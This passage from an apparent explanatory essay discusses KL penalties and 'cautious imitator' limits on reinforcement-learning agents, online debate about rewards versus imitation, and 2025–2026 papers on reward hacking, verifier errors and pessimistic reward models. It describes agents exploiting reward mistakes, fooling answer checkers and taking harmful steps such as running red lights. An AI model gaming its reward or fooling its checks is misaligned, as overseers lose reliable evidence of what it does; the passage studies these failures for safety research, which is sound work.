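log(agent's probability / lowest probability) ≥ log(agent's probability / true probability)

Averaging over the agent's actions shows that the agent diverges from the cautious imitator at least as much as it diverges from the real person. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

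This limit sometimes prevents the agent from acting. If the plausible candidates' predictions differ completely, the lowest probability for every action may be zero, and the agent has to stop and ask. The designers can give unfinished work a value of zero so that the agent acts whenever the limit allows, but people still have to be available.

The cautious imitator also still takes too much computation to build exactly. An approximation might train several neural networks and use the lowest of their probabilities. Ten networks would take roughly ten times the computation, both in training and in use, unless they shared parts, and the guarantee would fail if all ten made the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this for work where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. They had no experimental results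 for the remedy, and they expect it to allow only "decently-superhuman" performance.

### Rewards can reach further than habits

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that staying close to human behavior was more limiting than learning from rewards, because developers who can work out what to reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behavior would be. Another reader replied that rewards extend further, because people can recognize a won game of chess, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps that led to it.

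This seems right about usefulness. The shop can tell whether a table arrived undamaged and on time, even if no dispatcher would have thought of the route. An agent that has to stay close to the dispatcher's behaviour may never find that route, and a stronger penalty makes finding it less likely.

But the same difference helps to explain the danger. In a situation nobody has met before, the reward still gives the agent a goal, while the imitator's predictions of what a person would do are uncertain and so restrain the agent least. A reward for delivering undamaged tables also doesn't penalise running a red light on the way. The reply is most persuasive for tasks where people can judge both the result and the harm done along the way.

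### Tests and revisions since 2025

Cohen and colleagues' statement that all leading language models are trained with a KL penalty is now too broad. *KDRL* (2025) removes the KL constraint from its method for training reasoning models and cites several other recent methods as precedents. The question of whether the penalty is strong enough doesn't apply to systems trained without one.

Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the base policy with the latest version of the agent, so each stage permits another small departure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that k stages should lead to the same policy as a single stage with a penalty k times weaker. For the clerk's imitator, one stage with λ = 1 raises refusals from 25% to 48%, a second to 71%, a third to 87% and a fourth to 95%. A single stage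 with λ = 0.25 would also raise them to 95%.

The paper's experiments partly confirmed this. Resetting the base policy gave roughly the expected score on the reward model used in training. But the true reward, which measured what training was meant to improve, was significantly higher than in a single stage. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes. Distance from the original model therefore doesn't fully show whether an agent is exploiting its reward, although resets still remove any firm limit on how far the agent can move from that model.

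Two papers support the worry that the penalty's usefulness depends on the quality of the base policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies training in which a program checks the answers and can be fooled. Staying close to the base policy limits how much more often the model fools the checker, but the total stays small only if the base policy rarely fooled it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that staying close to a weak base policy limits performance. Loosening the penalty lets the agent improve but also lets it exploit mistakes in the reward again.

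*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead puts the caution into the reward, by training a reward model to avoid overestimating the quality of unfamiliar answers. Agents trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The pessimistic model made the penalty unnecessary, and training found good policies far from the base model.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants better performance than imitation provides. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the paper judged the policies by how often their answers beat human ones. A policy with a high win rate could still take harmful actions that are too rare to appear in the comparison.
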